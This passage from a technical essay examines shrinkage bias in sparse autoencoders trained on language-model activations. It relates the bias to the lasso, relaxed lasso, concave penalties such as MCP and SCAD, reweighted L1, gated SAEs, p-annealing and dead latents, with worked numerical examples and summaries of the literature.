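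Further training alone could have produced some of this improvement, so Yin and colleagues also ran a version in which the new activation function stayed fixed. For SAEs that started with a ReLU, most of the gain disappeared. The shape of the ReLU had therefore been reducing accuracy at the same L0, as the example with inputs of 2.5 and 10 suggests. They also prove that the best version of their SAE reconstructs at least as well as the best ReLU SAE with the same average L0, because the new function can reproduce a ReLU exactly. To prove an advantage over JumpReLU and TopK, they need the stronger assumption that a latent's input still helps predict the error in its code after the best overall rescaling of the codes.

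## Shrinkage bias and ways to remove it

When columns are orthonormal, the lasso subtracts λ from every large coefficient. When columns overlap, the amount varies between coefficients but still doesn't depend on their size. This bias also affects which variables the lasso selects.

### The bias when columns overlap

Let A be the set of columns that the lasso selects, and let s hold the signs of their coefficients. At the solution, the derivative of the objective with respect to each nonzero coefficient is zero, so every selected column has an inner product of exactly λ or −λ with the residual. Solving for the coefficients gives

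β̂ = (XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹Xₐᵀy − λ(XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹s

where Xₐ contains only the columns in A. The first term is ordinary least squares on the selected columns. The second is the shrinkage, which depends on λ, the signs and the overlaps between columns.

Suppose there is no noise and two perpendicular columns each have a true coefficient of 5. A third column has a true coefficient of zero and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them. With λ = 1, the lasso's estimates are 3.57, 3.57 and 0.71, so it shrinks the first two coefficients by 1.43 each and wrongly selects the third column.

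Shrinkage causes the lasso to select the false variable. If the lasso used only the two true columns, it would estimate 4 for each and leave one unit of each in the residual. The third column's inner product with that residual is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds λ. A smaller λ doesn't help, because the leftover signal shrinks in proportion to λ.

Something similar can happen when columns overlap only by chance. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) shows that with random columns, the signal left over by shrinkage acts as extra noise, and false variables enter the model while many true ones are still missing. This happens when the number of true variables is proportional to the number of observations n, but not when it is below a small constant times n/log p. For an SAE with 4,096 dimensions (n) and 65,536 latents (p), n/log p is about 370. Because the constant is unspecified,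 we can't tell which case applies to an SAE with 50 or 100 active latents.

### Why tuning for prediction adds false variables

Choosing λ by predictive accuracy is another reason a model can include false variables. The same λ controls both selection and shrinkage, so the value that predicts best is a compromise between excluding false variables and limiting the shrinkage of true ones.

We calculated the following example to show how much error the compromise can cause. There are 1,000 orthonormal columns, of which ten have a true coefficient of 20 and the rest have zero. Noise adds an error with standard deviation 1 to each least squares coefficient. The last column of the table gives the expected squared error summed over all coefficients. This error would be 10 for an analyst who knew which coefficients were nonzero.

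| Method | λ | Expected false variables | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, best λ for prediction | 1.95 | 51 | 61 |
| Lasso | 3.5 | 0.5 | 133 |
| Lasso, then least squares on its support | 3.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The lasso that predicts best selects about five false variables for every true one. Raising λ to 3.5 removes nearly all of them but more than doubles the error. The last two methods keep the high threshold without the bias it causes in the lasso. MCP does slightly better than refitting here because it gives a small coefficient to a false variable that barely passes the threshold, while refitting gives it the full least squares value.

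*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) reports the same pattern in simulations with correlated columns. With each method tuned on separate validation data, the lasso consistently chose much denser models than L0 search in the settings with 10 and 100 candidate variables. The paper attributes this to shrinkage, which made the sparser lasso models too biased to predict well.

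More data does not solve the problem. According to *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, the prediction-optimal penalty is inconsistent for finding the true model. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ, approaches that penalty as n grows, and *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) proves a related result for it.

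### Refitting and concave penalties

Statisticians have two main remedies for shrinkage bias. They can use a concave penalty, or they can choose variables with the lasso and then re-estimate the coefficients with less shrinkage.

Meinshausen's relaxed lasso, from 2007, takes the second approach. A common simplified version is

β̂(relaxed) = φβ̂(lasso) + (1 − φ)β̂(LS)

where β̂(LS) is least squares on the lasso's support and φ is between 0 and 1. Setting φ = 1 gives the lasso and φ = 0 removes the shrinkage entirely. As *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) explains, Meinshausen wanted to reduce both the bias and the number of noise variables that cross-validation lets in. The second goal is achievable because the analyst can now raise λ without increasing the shrinkage. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) reports a conjecture that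 tuning the relaxed lasso for prediction also leads to consistent selection, which is not true of the ordinary lasso.

Shrinkage is sometimes useful because it makes estimates less sensitive to noise. In the simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the lasso predicted better than L0 search when the signal-to-noise ratio was low. L0 search overtook it at a ratio of about 1.2 with 10 candidate variables and 0.4 with 100. With 1,000 candidates, L0 search often failed to overtake the lasso at any ratio tested, although the solver had only three minutes for each subset size and may not have found the best subsets. The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly every setting, because tuning φ let it keep the shrinkage when shrinkage helped. Hastie and colleagues did not test concave penalties, but expected their performance to fall between that of the lasso and L0 search.

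If we count the residual as noise, an SAE that explains 90% of the variance in its activations has a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, which is higher than any ratio in those simulations. The comparison is loose because the residual is not really noise, but it suggests that SAEs gain little from shrinkage.

*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2010) gives guarantees for full refitting, which applies least squares to the variables the lasso selects. Let k be the number of true variables. Under conditions that limit the correlations between columns, the lasso's prediction error is of order √(k·log p/n), compared with √(k/n) when the true variables are known in advance. Refitting has less bias than the lasso and does at least as well in order of magnitude, even if the lasso missed some true variables, because those variables have small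 coefficients. It does strictly better if the lasso finds all the true variables and selects few false ones relative to k. The improvement is at most of order √(log p), which is about 3 for 16,000 candidates.

False variables can also hurt the refit, because least squares gives them full-sized coefficients. In simulations with five true variables among 500, Belloni and Chernozhukov found that refitting helped most at intermediate signal strengths. When the signal was strong, dropping the lasso's smallest coefficients before refitting worked better. They prefer to drop as many as possible while the refitted model still fits the data better than the lasso did.

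*Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out that the relaxed lasso inherits the lasso's support, along with its weaknesses in selection. In the example with three overlapping columns, the lasso selects the false variable unless λ is so large that the true variables disappear too. Without noise, refitting would set the false variable's coefficient to zero, but with any noise the variable would stay in the model with a small coefficient. A concave penalty can keep it out. With MCP at λ = 1 and γ = 3, the true coefficients of 5, 5 and 0 are a local minimum of the objective, because MCP does not shrink the large coefficients and so leaves nothing in the residual for the third column to explain.

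### Feature suppression in SAEs

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty have the same bias. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to it in early 2024. Wright and Sharkey started with one latent and one feature, which is either absent or present with strength g. Their loss divides the squared error by the activation dimension d and adds c times the code. If the latent's value is a when the feature is present, the loss on those tokens is

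(g − a)²/d + ca

and the minimum is at a = g − cd/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature by cd/2, and if g is below cd/2 the latent never activates. In the SAEs they trained, c was 0.002 and d was 512, which makes cd/2 about 0.5. By this formula, a feature of strength 5 loses a tenth of its value and a feature of strength 1 loses half. How often the feature occurs makes no difference, because it multiplies both terms of the loss equally.

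To see whether this happens in practice, Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the norm of the original activations.

That figure probably overstates the shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original if it is incomplete. An unbiased SAE that left 20% of the mean squared norm unexplained would have a norm ratio of about 0.89, close to what Wright and Sharkey measured.

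Their next experiment is better evidence. They gave each latent a trainable scaling factor, froze the encoder, and trained the scaling factors and the decoder without a sparsity penalty. The norm ratio in the first five layers rose from 0.84–0.89 to 0.92–0.98, and squared error fell by about 9%. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. It rises when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the fine-tuning removed 24% of that increase. Training the original SAE for longer with the penalty had almost no effect. Training only the scaling factors removed 6% of the squared error and 16% of the perplexity increase, so correcting the scale accounts for roughly two-thirds of the benefit.

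This procedure is a form of post-lasso refitting, as Wright and Sharkey note. Freezing the encoder fixes which latents are active on each token, just as post-lasso least squares fixes the support. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active, because nothing in the loss penalized this.

A scaling factor only approximates post-lasso least squares, which would solve for new coefficients on every token. The factor is the same on all tokens, so it can correct the shrinkage exactly at only one activation strength, and some shrinkage remains in latents whose strength varies.

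### The unexpected effect of firing frequency

The one-feature derivation predicts that weak latents need larger scaling factors than strong ones and that firing frequency should not matter. In layer 5, scaling factors fell with activation strength as predicted (correlation −0.71 on a log scale), but they also rose with firing frequency (0.79). The correlation with frequency was still 0.65 after controlling for strength. Latents that fired often but weakly were the most suppressed.

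Wright and Sharkey did not explain this result. They discuss one way frequency could matter, regression dilution, but it predicts a different result. Noise in a regression's input makes the best-fitting slope smaller, and a latent's input is noisy because other features overlap with its encoder direction. For a feature of strength 1 that is present on a share q of tokens, with mean-zero interference of variance 0.01, the best linear estimate multiplies the input by q/(q + 0.01). This factor is 0.91 for a feature present on 10% of tokens but only 0.5 for one present on 1%. A threshold would reduce the problem by filtering out weak interference.

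Dilution therefore affects rare features most, but the scaling factors were largest for common latents. Wright and Sharkey also expected dilution to have no effect on the scaling factors, since it arises in the encoder and they trained only the decoder side. Overlap between latents is another possible explanation. The general formula for the lasso's bias includes (XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹, so a latent's shrinkage depends on which others are active with it. The one-feature derivation leaves this out. No one has tested whether common latents tend to overlap in ways that increase their shrinkage.

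### Gated SAEs

Wright and Sharkey corrected the magnitudes after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead built the correction into the SAE. An ordinary encoder uses the same number to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate how strong it is. The L1 penalty is needed for the decision but biases the estimate, so a Gated SAE computes them separately:

- Gate: the latent is active if w·h + b is positive.
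- Magnitude: if it is active, its value is ReLU(r(w·h) + b′).

Here w is the latent's encoder direction, and r is a positive scale. The gate and the magnitude share w, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. This encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's input, w·h + b. The gate's on-off output, like JumpReLU's threshold, has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a second reconstruction loss that uses the positive part of w·h + b as if it were the code. Without this second loss, the penalty would push the gates shut. The loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values can't distort the dictionary directly. Performance dropped when this loss also trained the decoder.

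They also devised a better measure of shrinkage than the ratio of norms. It is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to minimize the squared error, and it equals

E‖ĥ‖² / E[ĥ·h]

where E is the average over tokens. If every reconstruction is 0.8 times the original, the measure is 0.8. If an SAE misses part of the activation but reconstructs the rest at the right size, the measure is 1. Gated SAEs scored close to 1 on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B. Ordinary SAEs scored below 1, and their scores got worse as the L1 penalty increased.

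Gated SAEs also reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. At many sites tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, they needed about half as many active latents to preserve the language model's performance equally well. The ordinary SAEs had 50% more latents to offset the extra compute needed to train a gate. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found the two types about equally interpretable.

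The L1 penalty causes problems besides shrinkage. Working with the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of ordinary SAEs and trained a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. The rest must have come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both.

To separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, the researchers discarded the encoders and computed codes with gradient pursuit, an iterative algorithm that adds dictionary columns one at a time. The best Gated dictionary was only slightly better than the best ordinary one, so most of the difference seems to come from the encoder. But the best ordinary dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents per token, while the best Gated dictionary came from one with about 20. Ordinary SAEs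 trained with a strong penalty had worse dictionaries, even when tested at high sparsity.

A penalty can distort a dictionary by favoring latents that merge features. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions often appear together, each with strength 1. Separate latents have a total activation of 2, but a single latent pointing midway between the two directions needs an activation of only 1.41. The L1 penalty is therefore 29% lower with the merged latent. A concave penalty would not remove this advantage and could increase it. Merging halves the L0 penalty, for example.

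### Bias without a sparsity penalty

Latents can underestimate features even when the loss has no penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs whose loss contains only the reconstruction error. The encoder has no offsets and uses the same directions as the decoder. In one example, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code is 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears.

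Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, but it is different from the lasso's bias. The code (0.5, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly, so changing it cannot reduce the reconstruction error. Every code of the form (0.5, 0.2 + t, t) fits equally well, and the true one has t = 0.8. The L1 penalty, the L0 penalty and any increasing concave penalty all favor t = 0. Changing the penalty cannot recover the true values, because the language model has added the two features together and the activation no longer contains enough information to separate them.

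The second example combines this problem with a weak encoder. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The one-pass encoder produces the code 0.3, 0 and 0. Adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activation unchanged, so no method could determine the amount they have in common. But a solver that allowed only nonnegative codes would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the activation exactly.

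Cui and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem for features that almost never occur together. They assume that each feature is independently absent with probability S and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. As S approaches 1, an encoder that uses the true feature directions is optimal and recovers the features exactly. In this limit, a token that has any features almost always has just one, and that feature gives every other latent an input of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero.

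The theorem's conditions are far from those of a language model. SAEs usually have tens of active latents per token. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions with no positive inner products between them, so a dictionary with 16 latents per dimension cannot meet that condition. Cui and colleagues note that JumpReLU and TopK can tolerate some positive overlap because they can set weak inputs to zero.

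They also state that when the number of latents equals the number of features, the optimal encoder is unique apart from the order of its latents, but this is not true in general. Suppose four features point north, south, east and west in a plane. An SAE whose four latents point northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but none of its latents matches a feature. This SAE would incur a larger sparsity penalty than one whose latents match the features, because it needs two latents with activations of 0.71 to represent one feature of strength 1. So although a sparsity penalty causes shrinkage, an SAE may need one to find the features' directions.

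To reduce interference, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted SAE, which weights the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation. The method is unrelated to reweighted L1 methods in statistics, which change the penalty on each coefficient. On Pythia-160M, the weights raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. Reweighting could not correct the code in the first example, because its reconstruction error is zero in every dimension under any weights.

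### What a concave penalty can remove

A concave penalty can remove the part of the bias that comes from the slope of the penalty. For penalties such as SCAD and MCP, the formula for the lasso's bias still holds at a solution if we replace λ with each coefficient's own slope:

β̂ = (XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹Xₐᵀy − (XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹v

Here v holds the slope of the penalty at each selected coefficient, multiplied by the coefficient's sign. Under MCP, the second term vanishes if all the active latents on a token are above γλ. If one of them is weaker, its slope is still positive, and the matrix can spread some of the resulting bias to the latents it overlaps with, including strong ones. In an SAE, this formula describes the best code for a fixed dictionary, which the encoder may not produce.

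*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate the penalty's bias from errors in the encoder. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, then fixed the active latents on each input and recalculated their magnitudes to minimize reconstruction error. This is closer to post-lasso refitting than Wright and Sharkey's method is, because it corrects each input separately. In an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, refitting raised the magnitudes by 22.5% on average and cut the squared error by 91%. In a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, it barely changed the average magnitude but still cut the error by 65%.

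Bal treats the 91% as a measure of shrinkage, but the TopK result suggests that much of it was ordinary encoder error, with some latents too high and others too low. A concave penalty would not correct those errors. The change in average magnitude is a more specific sign of the penalty's bias, and researchers can measure it in a real SAE without knowing the true features. Neither number would detect the interference in Cui and colleagues' first example, where the reconstruction is already perfect and refitting would change nothing.

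## Reweighted L1, local minima and starting points

A concave penalty shrinks large coefficients less than the L1 penalty does, but it can give the objective several local minima, so the estimate may depend on where the solver starts. Most statistical work on this problem shows either that a good start leads to the right minimum or that all the minima are close to the true coefficients.

### Replacing the log penalty with its tangent

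A concave curve never rises above its tangents. If b is the current estimate of a coefficient, the log penalty therefore satisfies

log(|β| + δ) ≤ log(|b| + δ) + (|β| − |b|)/(|b| + δ)

with equality when |β| = |b|. The right-hand side is a straight line in |β|. Putting it in place of the penalty gives a lasso in which coefficient j has its own weight:

minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(w₁|β₁| + … + wₚ|βₚ|), with wⱼ = 1/(|bⱼ| + δ)

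The reweighted L1 method in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) starts with all weights equal to 1, solves the weighted L1 problem, computes new weights from the solution, and solves again. (The paper uses ε for δ.) A large coefficient gets a small weight, so the next round shrinks it less. From the second round on, no round can raise the log-penalized objective, because each round minimizes an upper bound that equals the objective at the previous estimate.

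With orthonormal columns, each round subtracts λwⱼ from the least squares coefficient u and returns zero if the result is negative. The table shows three rounds at λ = 1 and δ = 0.5, starting from the lasso.

| Input u | Lasso | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.78 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

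The input of 5 regains most of its lost value in one round, because its weight falls from 1 to 0.22. The input of 1.2 has a lasso estimate of 0.2, which raises its weight to 1.43 and sets its estimate to zero.

The constant δ determines how easily a coefficient can return from zero. A coefficient at zero has weight 1/δ, so it returns only if u exceeds λ/δ, which is 2 in this example but would be 10 with δ = 0.1. For the input of 1.8, an estimate that starts at zero instead of at the lasso estimate stays at zero, although 1.22 gives a lower objective. Starting at the lasso estimate can also lead to the worse solution. For an input of 1.55, the estimate climbs from 0.55 toward 0.75, although zero is better. With δ = 1 there is only one minimum and the start doesn't matter, but reweighting then separates large coefficients from small ones less strongly. A coefficient of zero has 6 times the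 weight of a coefficient of 5, compared with 51 times at δ = 0.1. Candès and colleagues recommend setting δ slightly below the expected size of the nonzero coefficients.

Reweighting can also correct the support when columns overlap. In the earlier example with three columns and true coefficients of 5, 5 and 0, the lasso estimated 3.57, 3.57 and 0.71. With δ = 0.5, these estimates give new weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.82. After one round of reweighting, the estimates are 4.75, 4.75 and 0. The third estimate is zero because the first two are now only 0.25 below their true values, so the third column's inner product with the residual is 0.29, well below its weight.

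In noiseless tests with 100 observations of 256 coefficients, Candès and colleagues found that L1 needed about four observations per nonzero coefficient and reweighted L1 about three. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds of reweighting. The nonzero coefficients followed a normal distribution, so some were much larger than others. In a similar test where every nonzero coefficient was 1 or −1, reweighting barely helped, probably because no coefficient was easier to identify than the rest. Any benefit for an SAE would therefore depend on how much feature strengths differ within a token.

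Candès and colleagues also tested reweighting on noisy data with eight true variables among 256, using a close relative of the lasso followed by least squares. Reweighting reduced the average number of false variables from 3.25 to 0.5 and dropped almost no true ones.

Reweighting sometimes cannot correct the lasso's mistake. Candès and colleagues illustrate weighted L1 with two observations and three columns, (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The true coefficients are 0, 1 and 0, so y is (1, 1). Ordinary L1 chooses ⅓, 0 and ⅓, which also fit exactly but sum to ⅔ instead of 1. Fixed weights of 3, 1 and 3 would give the right answer, but by our calculation the algorithm never finds suitable weights from its usual start. The L1 solution sets the second coefficient to zero, so that coefficient gets the largest weight, and every later round returns the same solution, whatever δ is. If δ is below ⅓, the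 true coefficients have the lower log penalty, so the algorithm has stopped at a local minimum that is not the global one.

### One step from a good start

The adaptive lasso (Zou, 2006) reweights only once. It takes an initial estimate, such as least squares, and solves a single lasso with weights 1/|bⱼ| or a power of this. *One-Step Sparse Estimates in Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood Models* (Zou and Li, 2008) extends this approach to general concave penalties through the local linear approximation (LLA). LLA replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current estimate, so the total weight on coefficient j becomes the penalty's slope p′(|bⱼ|). One step with the log penalty at δ = 0 has the same form as the adaptive lasso. Zou and Li also proved that the tangent is the tightest convex upper bound that touches the penalty at the current estimate.

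For MCP, the slope is max(0, λ − |bⱼ|/γ), a weight that *A block-coordinate descent framework for non-convex composite optimization* (2026) also uses. Coefficients that start above γλ have no penalty in the next round. Furuhashi and colleagues describe an equivalent view, in which MCP is the smallest value of

ω|β| + (γ/2)(ω − λ)²

over all nonnegative weights ω. The best ω is the same slope, so LLA for MCP amounts to choosing the best weights and the best coefficients in turn.

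Fan, Xue and Zou (2014) proved in *Strong Oracle Optimality of Folded Concave Penalized Estimation* that one reweighting step can recover the least squares fit on the true support. Suppose the true nonzero coefficients all exceed (γ + 1)λ in absolute value and every initial estimate is within λ of the truth. Each nonzero coefficient then starts above γλ and gets a weight of zero, while every other coefficient starts at λ or below and gets a weight of at least (1 − 1/γ)λ. The next round therefore penalizes only the variables outside the true support, and its solution is the least squares fit provided that none of their columns has too large an inner product with the residual. If the least squares coefficients also exceed γλ, another round returns the same solution.

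In the three-column example with λ = 1 and γ = 3, the two large lasso estimates are above 3, so one round returns 5, 5 and 0 exactly. The lasso's largest error is 1.43, which exceeds λ, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A good starting point is harder to find when there are more variables than observations. Zou and Li start from the least squares estimate, which is unavailable in that case. In their simulations with 50 observations and 12 variables, one-step SCAD selected exactly the three true variables in 77% of datasets, compared with 68% for SCAD computed by an older iterative method.

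Fan and colleagues start from the lasso instead. Their basic bound requires the concave penalty's λ to be at least 4√k/κ times the lasso's, where k is the number of true variables and κ measures how far nearly sparse combinations of columns stay from zero. With columns on the usual scale, κ is at most 1, so for 50 active latents the factor is at least 28. With γ = 3, the nonzero coefficients would then have to exceed 113 times the lasso's λ. They note that a different condition on the columns removes the √k. They also give a version that starts from zero, where the first round is a lasso with the same λ. The basic bound would then require 4√k/κ to be at most 1, which is impossible on the usual scale.

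### When the starting point matters less

MCP's slope falls at rate 1/γ. The objective stays convex if the squared error curves upward at least this fast in every direction, so the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX must be at least 1/γ. For orthonormal columns this eigenvalue is 1, so any γ above 1 works. For two unit-length columns with cosine similarity 0.9, it is 0.1, so γ must be at least 10, and MCP then shrinks every coefficient smaller than 10λ in magnitude.

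When X has more columns than observations, some changes to the coefficients leave Xβ the same. The squared error is flat in those directions and XᵀX has an eigenvalue of zero, so no finite γ makes the objective convex. An SAE with 65,536 latents and 4,096 dimensions has at least 61,440 independent flat directions.

Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, point out that finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in general. They proved that a solver often doesn't need it. Their theorem requires the squared error to curve upward only in directions that are close to sparse. For linear regression, the condition on a direction v is

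‖Xv‖²/n ≥ α‖v‖² − τ(log p/n)‖v‖₁²

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v, and α and τ are constants. The last term is small when v has few nonzero entries, so the condition rules out flat directions that involve only a few coefficients. It allows those that involve many.

Let μ be the fastest rate at which the penalty's slope falls, which is 1/γ for MCP and 1/(a − 1) for SCAD. The theorem assumes that ¾μ is less than α, that there are enough observations, and that the solver searches a bounded region containing the truth. It also assumes that λ is large enough to dominate the noise but not too large. Then every stationary point, including every local minimum, is within

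6λ√k/(4α − 3μ)

of the true coefficients.

For large samples of independent variables with variance 1, we can take α = ½. The bound is then 3λ√k for the lasso and 6λ√k for MCP with γ = 3. The bound limits the error at MCP's local minima, but it doesn't show that MCP is better than the lasso, and an estimate can satisfy it with the wrong support. Simulations by Loh and Wainwright suggest that the condition on μ is stricter than necessary, although the local minima became unreliable when μ was much larger than α.

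Fan and colleagues analyzed one specific solution because they considered the known conditions for a unique sparse local minimum too strong to be realistic. They found several sparse local minima in their simulations. Loh and Wainwright's result is compatible with this, since it allows many local minima as long as they are all near the true parameters.

An SAE's dictionary may not satisfy their condition. If two columns have cosine similarity 0.9, the curvature is only 0.1 along the sparse direction that shifts activation from one to the other. Apart from the small correction term, α can then be at most 0.1, so γ must exceed 7.5. So a few pairs of near-duplicate latents are enough to force the penalty close to L1.

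The theorem also excludes Lq penalties with q below 1. Their slope is infinite at zero, so the all-zero solution is always a local minimum, however strong the evidence for nonzero coefficients.

### Reweighting the latents of an SAE

In regression, the main computational argument for the L1 penalty is that it keeps the problem convex. SAE training is nonconvex under any penalty, because the reconstruction multiplies a learned dictionary by learned codes. Swapping two latents leaves the loss unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights usually raises it. The convexity argument applies only to finding codes for a fixed dictionary. A concave penalty may add local minima to SAE training, but training with L1 isn't guaranteed to reach a global minimum either.

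A latent in an SAE has a different activation on every token, so when the L1 penalty is reweighted, the latent's penalty weight could change from token to token or stay the same for all of them. This choice doesn't arise in an ordinary regression, and the two options lead to different estimators.

With per-token weights, latent j has a weight of 1/(zⱼ + δ) on a token where its activation is zⱼ. If training recomputes this weight at every step and treats it as a constant in the gradient, the gradient of the penalty with respect to zⱼ is λ/(zⱼ + δ). This is also the gradient of λ log(zⱼ + δ), so this form of reweighting is identical to training with the log penalty. It becomes a separate method only if the weights come from somewhere else, such as an already trained SAE. The one-step theorems would then apply only if that SAE's codes were accurate, and SAE codes did poorly in the synthetic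 comparison with FISTA.

Each latent could have its own weight, 1/(z̄ⱼ + δ), where z̄ⱼ is the latent's average activation over all tokens. This weight is the slope of log(z̄ⱼ + δ), a concave penalty on the average. For any one latent, the penalty still rises in proportion to its activation on each token, so strong activations are shrunk no less than weak ones. The weights mainly determine which latents stay in use. Suppose two latents both have strength 5 when active, but one fires on a tenth of tokens and the other on one in 100,000. With δ = 0.01, the rare latent's weight is about 50 times larger, which could eliminate it even if it represents a real feature. Averaging only over the tokens where a latent is active would give both the same weight.

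### Raising the nonconvexity gradually

In *Perfect reconstruction of sparse signals with piecewise continuous nonconvex penalties*, Sakata and Obuchi (2019) studied the SCAD and MCP penalties on noiseless problems with random columns. In theory, strongly concave versions of these penalties can recover signals that have too many nonzero coefficients for L1 to recover. Approximate message passing, an iterative thresholding algorithm, often failed to find these solutions because stronger concavity left fewer starting points from which it converged to the true signal. Adjusting the concavity during the run restored part of the lost performance.

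Graduated nonconvexity is a general strategy of this kind. The solver starts with an easy objective and makes it more concave in stages. According to Zou and Li, it was first used to reconstruct images, takes a lot of computation, and requires a sequence of tuning parameters. Unlike LLA, it doesn't guarantee that each step improves the objective.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, applied the same idea to SAEs. Their method, p-annealing, uses the penalty

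λ(z₁ᵖ + … + zₘᵖ)

and keeps p at 1 for the first part of training, which is the ordinary L1 penalty. It then lowers p steadily to 0.2. Each time p changes, the method rescales λ so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same. In early experiments with a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak at the start, and the results were worse than with a fixed p.

Karvonen and colleagues start at p = 1 because training with a low p tended to get stuck in local minima. The slope of the penalty, pλzᵖ⁻¹, may explain this. At p = 0.2, the slope is about 140 times larger at an activation of 0.01 than at an activation of 5. Early in training, a useful latent may still have weak activations because its direction is poor, and a steep penalty can push those activations to zero before the direction improves.

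They tested p-annealing on two small language models trained only on the moves of chess or Othello games. These models track the state of the board internally, so they could compare latents with known properties such as "there is a knight on f3". One of their measures, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the resulting F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Another, board reconstruction, measures how well the board can be rebuilt from latents that detect properties with at least 95% precision.

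SAEs trained with p-annealing had consistently better coverage and much less shrinkage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. Their coverage was similar to that of Gated SAEs, which need more computation, although Gated SAEs sometimes preserved the game model's predictions better. No SAE came close to finding every property. The best coverage was 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99.

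These results support combining a concave penalty with a gradual schedule, but they don't show how much the schedule contributes. The comparison with L1 changes both, and Karvonen and colleagues mention the problems with a fixed low p only as an observation from initial experiments.

### Dead latents

An SAE can also lose a latent permanently. If a latent's input is negative on every token, the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so the reconstruction loss gives the encoder weights no gradient. The decoder column gets none either, because its gradient is proportional to the latent's activation. The sparsity penalty is already zero and has no effect. The basic loss therefore can't revive the latent, which is called dead. A TopK latent that never ranks among the K largest has the same problem.

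Dead latents have no counterpart in regression. A lasso solver checks every column against the residual, including those with zero coefficients, so a zero coefficient can become nonzero again. This is possible even in reweighted L1 if the evidence exceeds λ/δ. A dead latent cannot return, however well its column would explain the residual, because the encoder never tests it. Dead latents can be common, as they were in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

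*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) discusses two remedies for dead latents. Resampling gives them new weights that point toward directions the SAE reconstructs poorly. The other remedy adds a second reconstruction loss that uses only dead latents, which gives them the gradient they otherwise lack. Both resemble the lasso solver's check of unused columns.

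### Spurious minima in dictionary learning

Tang and colleagues also offer a theory of how SAEs get stuck. They leave out the sparsity penalty and the offsets, and assume features are so rare that almost every token has at most one. The loss then reduces to a separate reconstruction error for each feature.

As long as the set of features each latent responds to doesn't change, this loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. A partial minimum is a point where changing either one alone cannot reduce the loss. In the paper's smallest example, the first of two latents responds to two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second latent is dead. The first latent's decoder column is (½, ½), so the SAE reconstructs both features as (½, ½), and the total squared error is 1. Using one latent for each feature would reduce the error to zero.

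In this example, training is stuck only because the second latent is dead. A single latent can reconstruct along only one direction, and by our calculation no choice of encoder and decoder gets the error below 1. Training could rotate the first latent until it represented just one of the features, but this would not change the loss, which can fall only if the second latent becomes active again.

Their general theorem covers SAEs with at least as many latents as features. If an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features, then there is a partial minimum with that division and a positive loss. Every such minimum includes a dead latent, because some features share a latent and there are at least as many latents as features.

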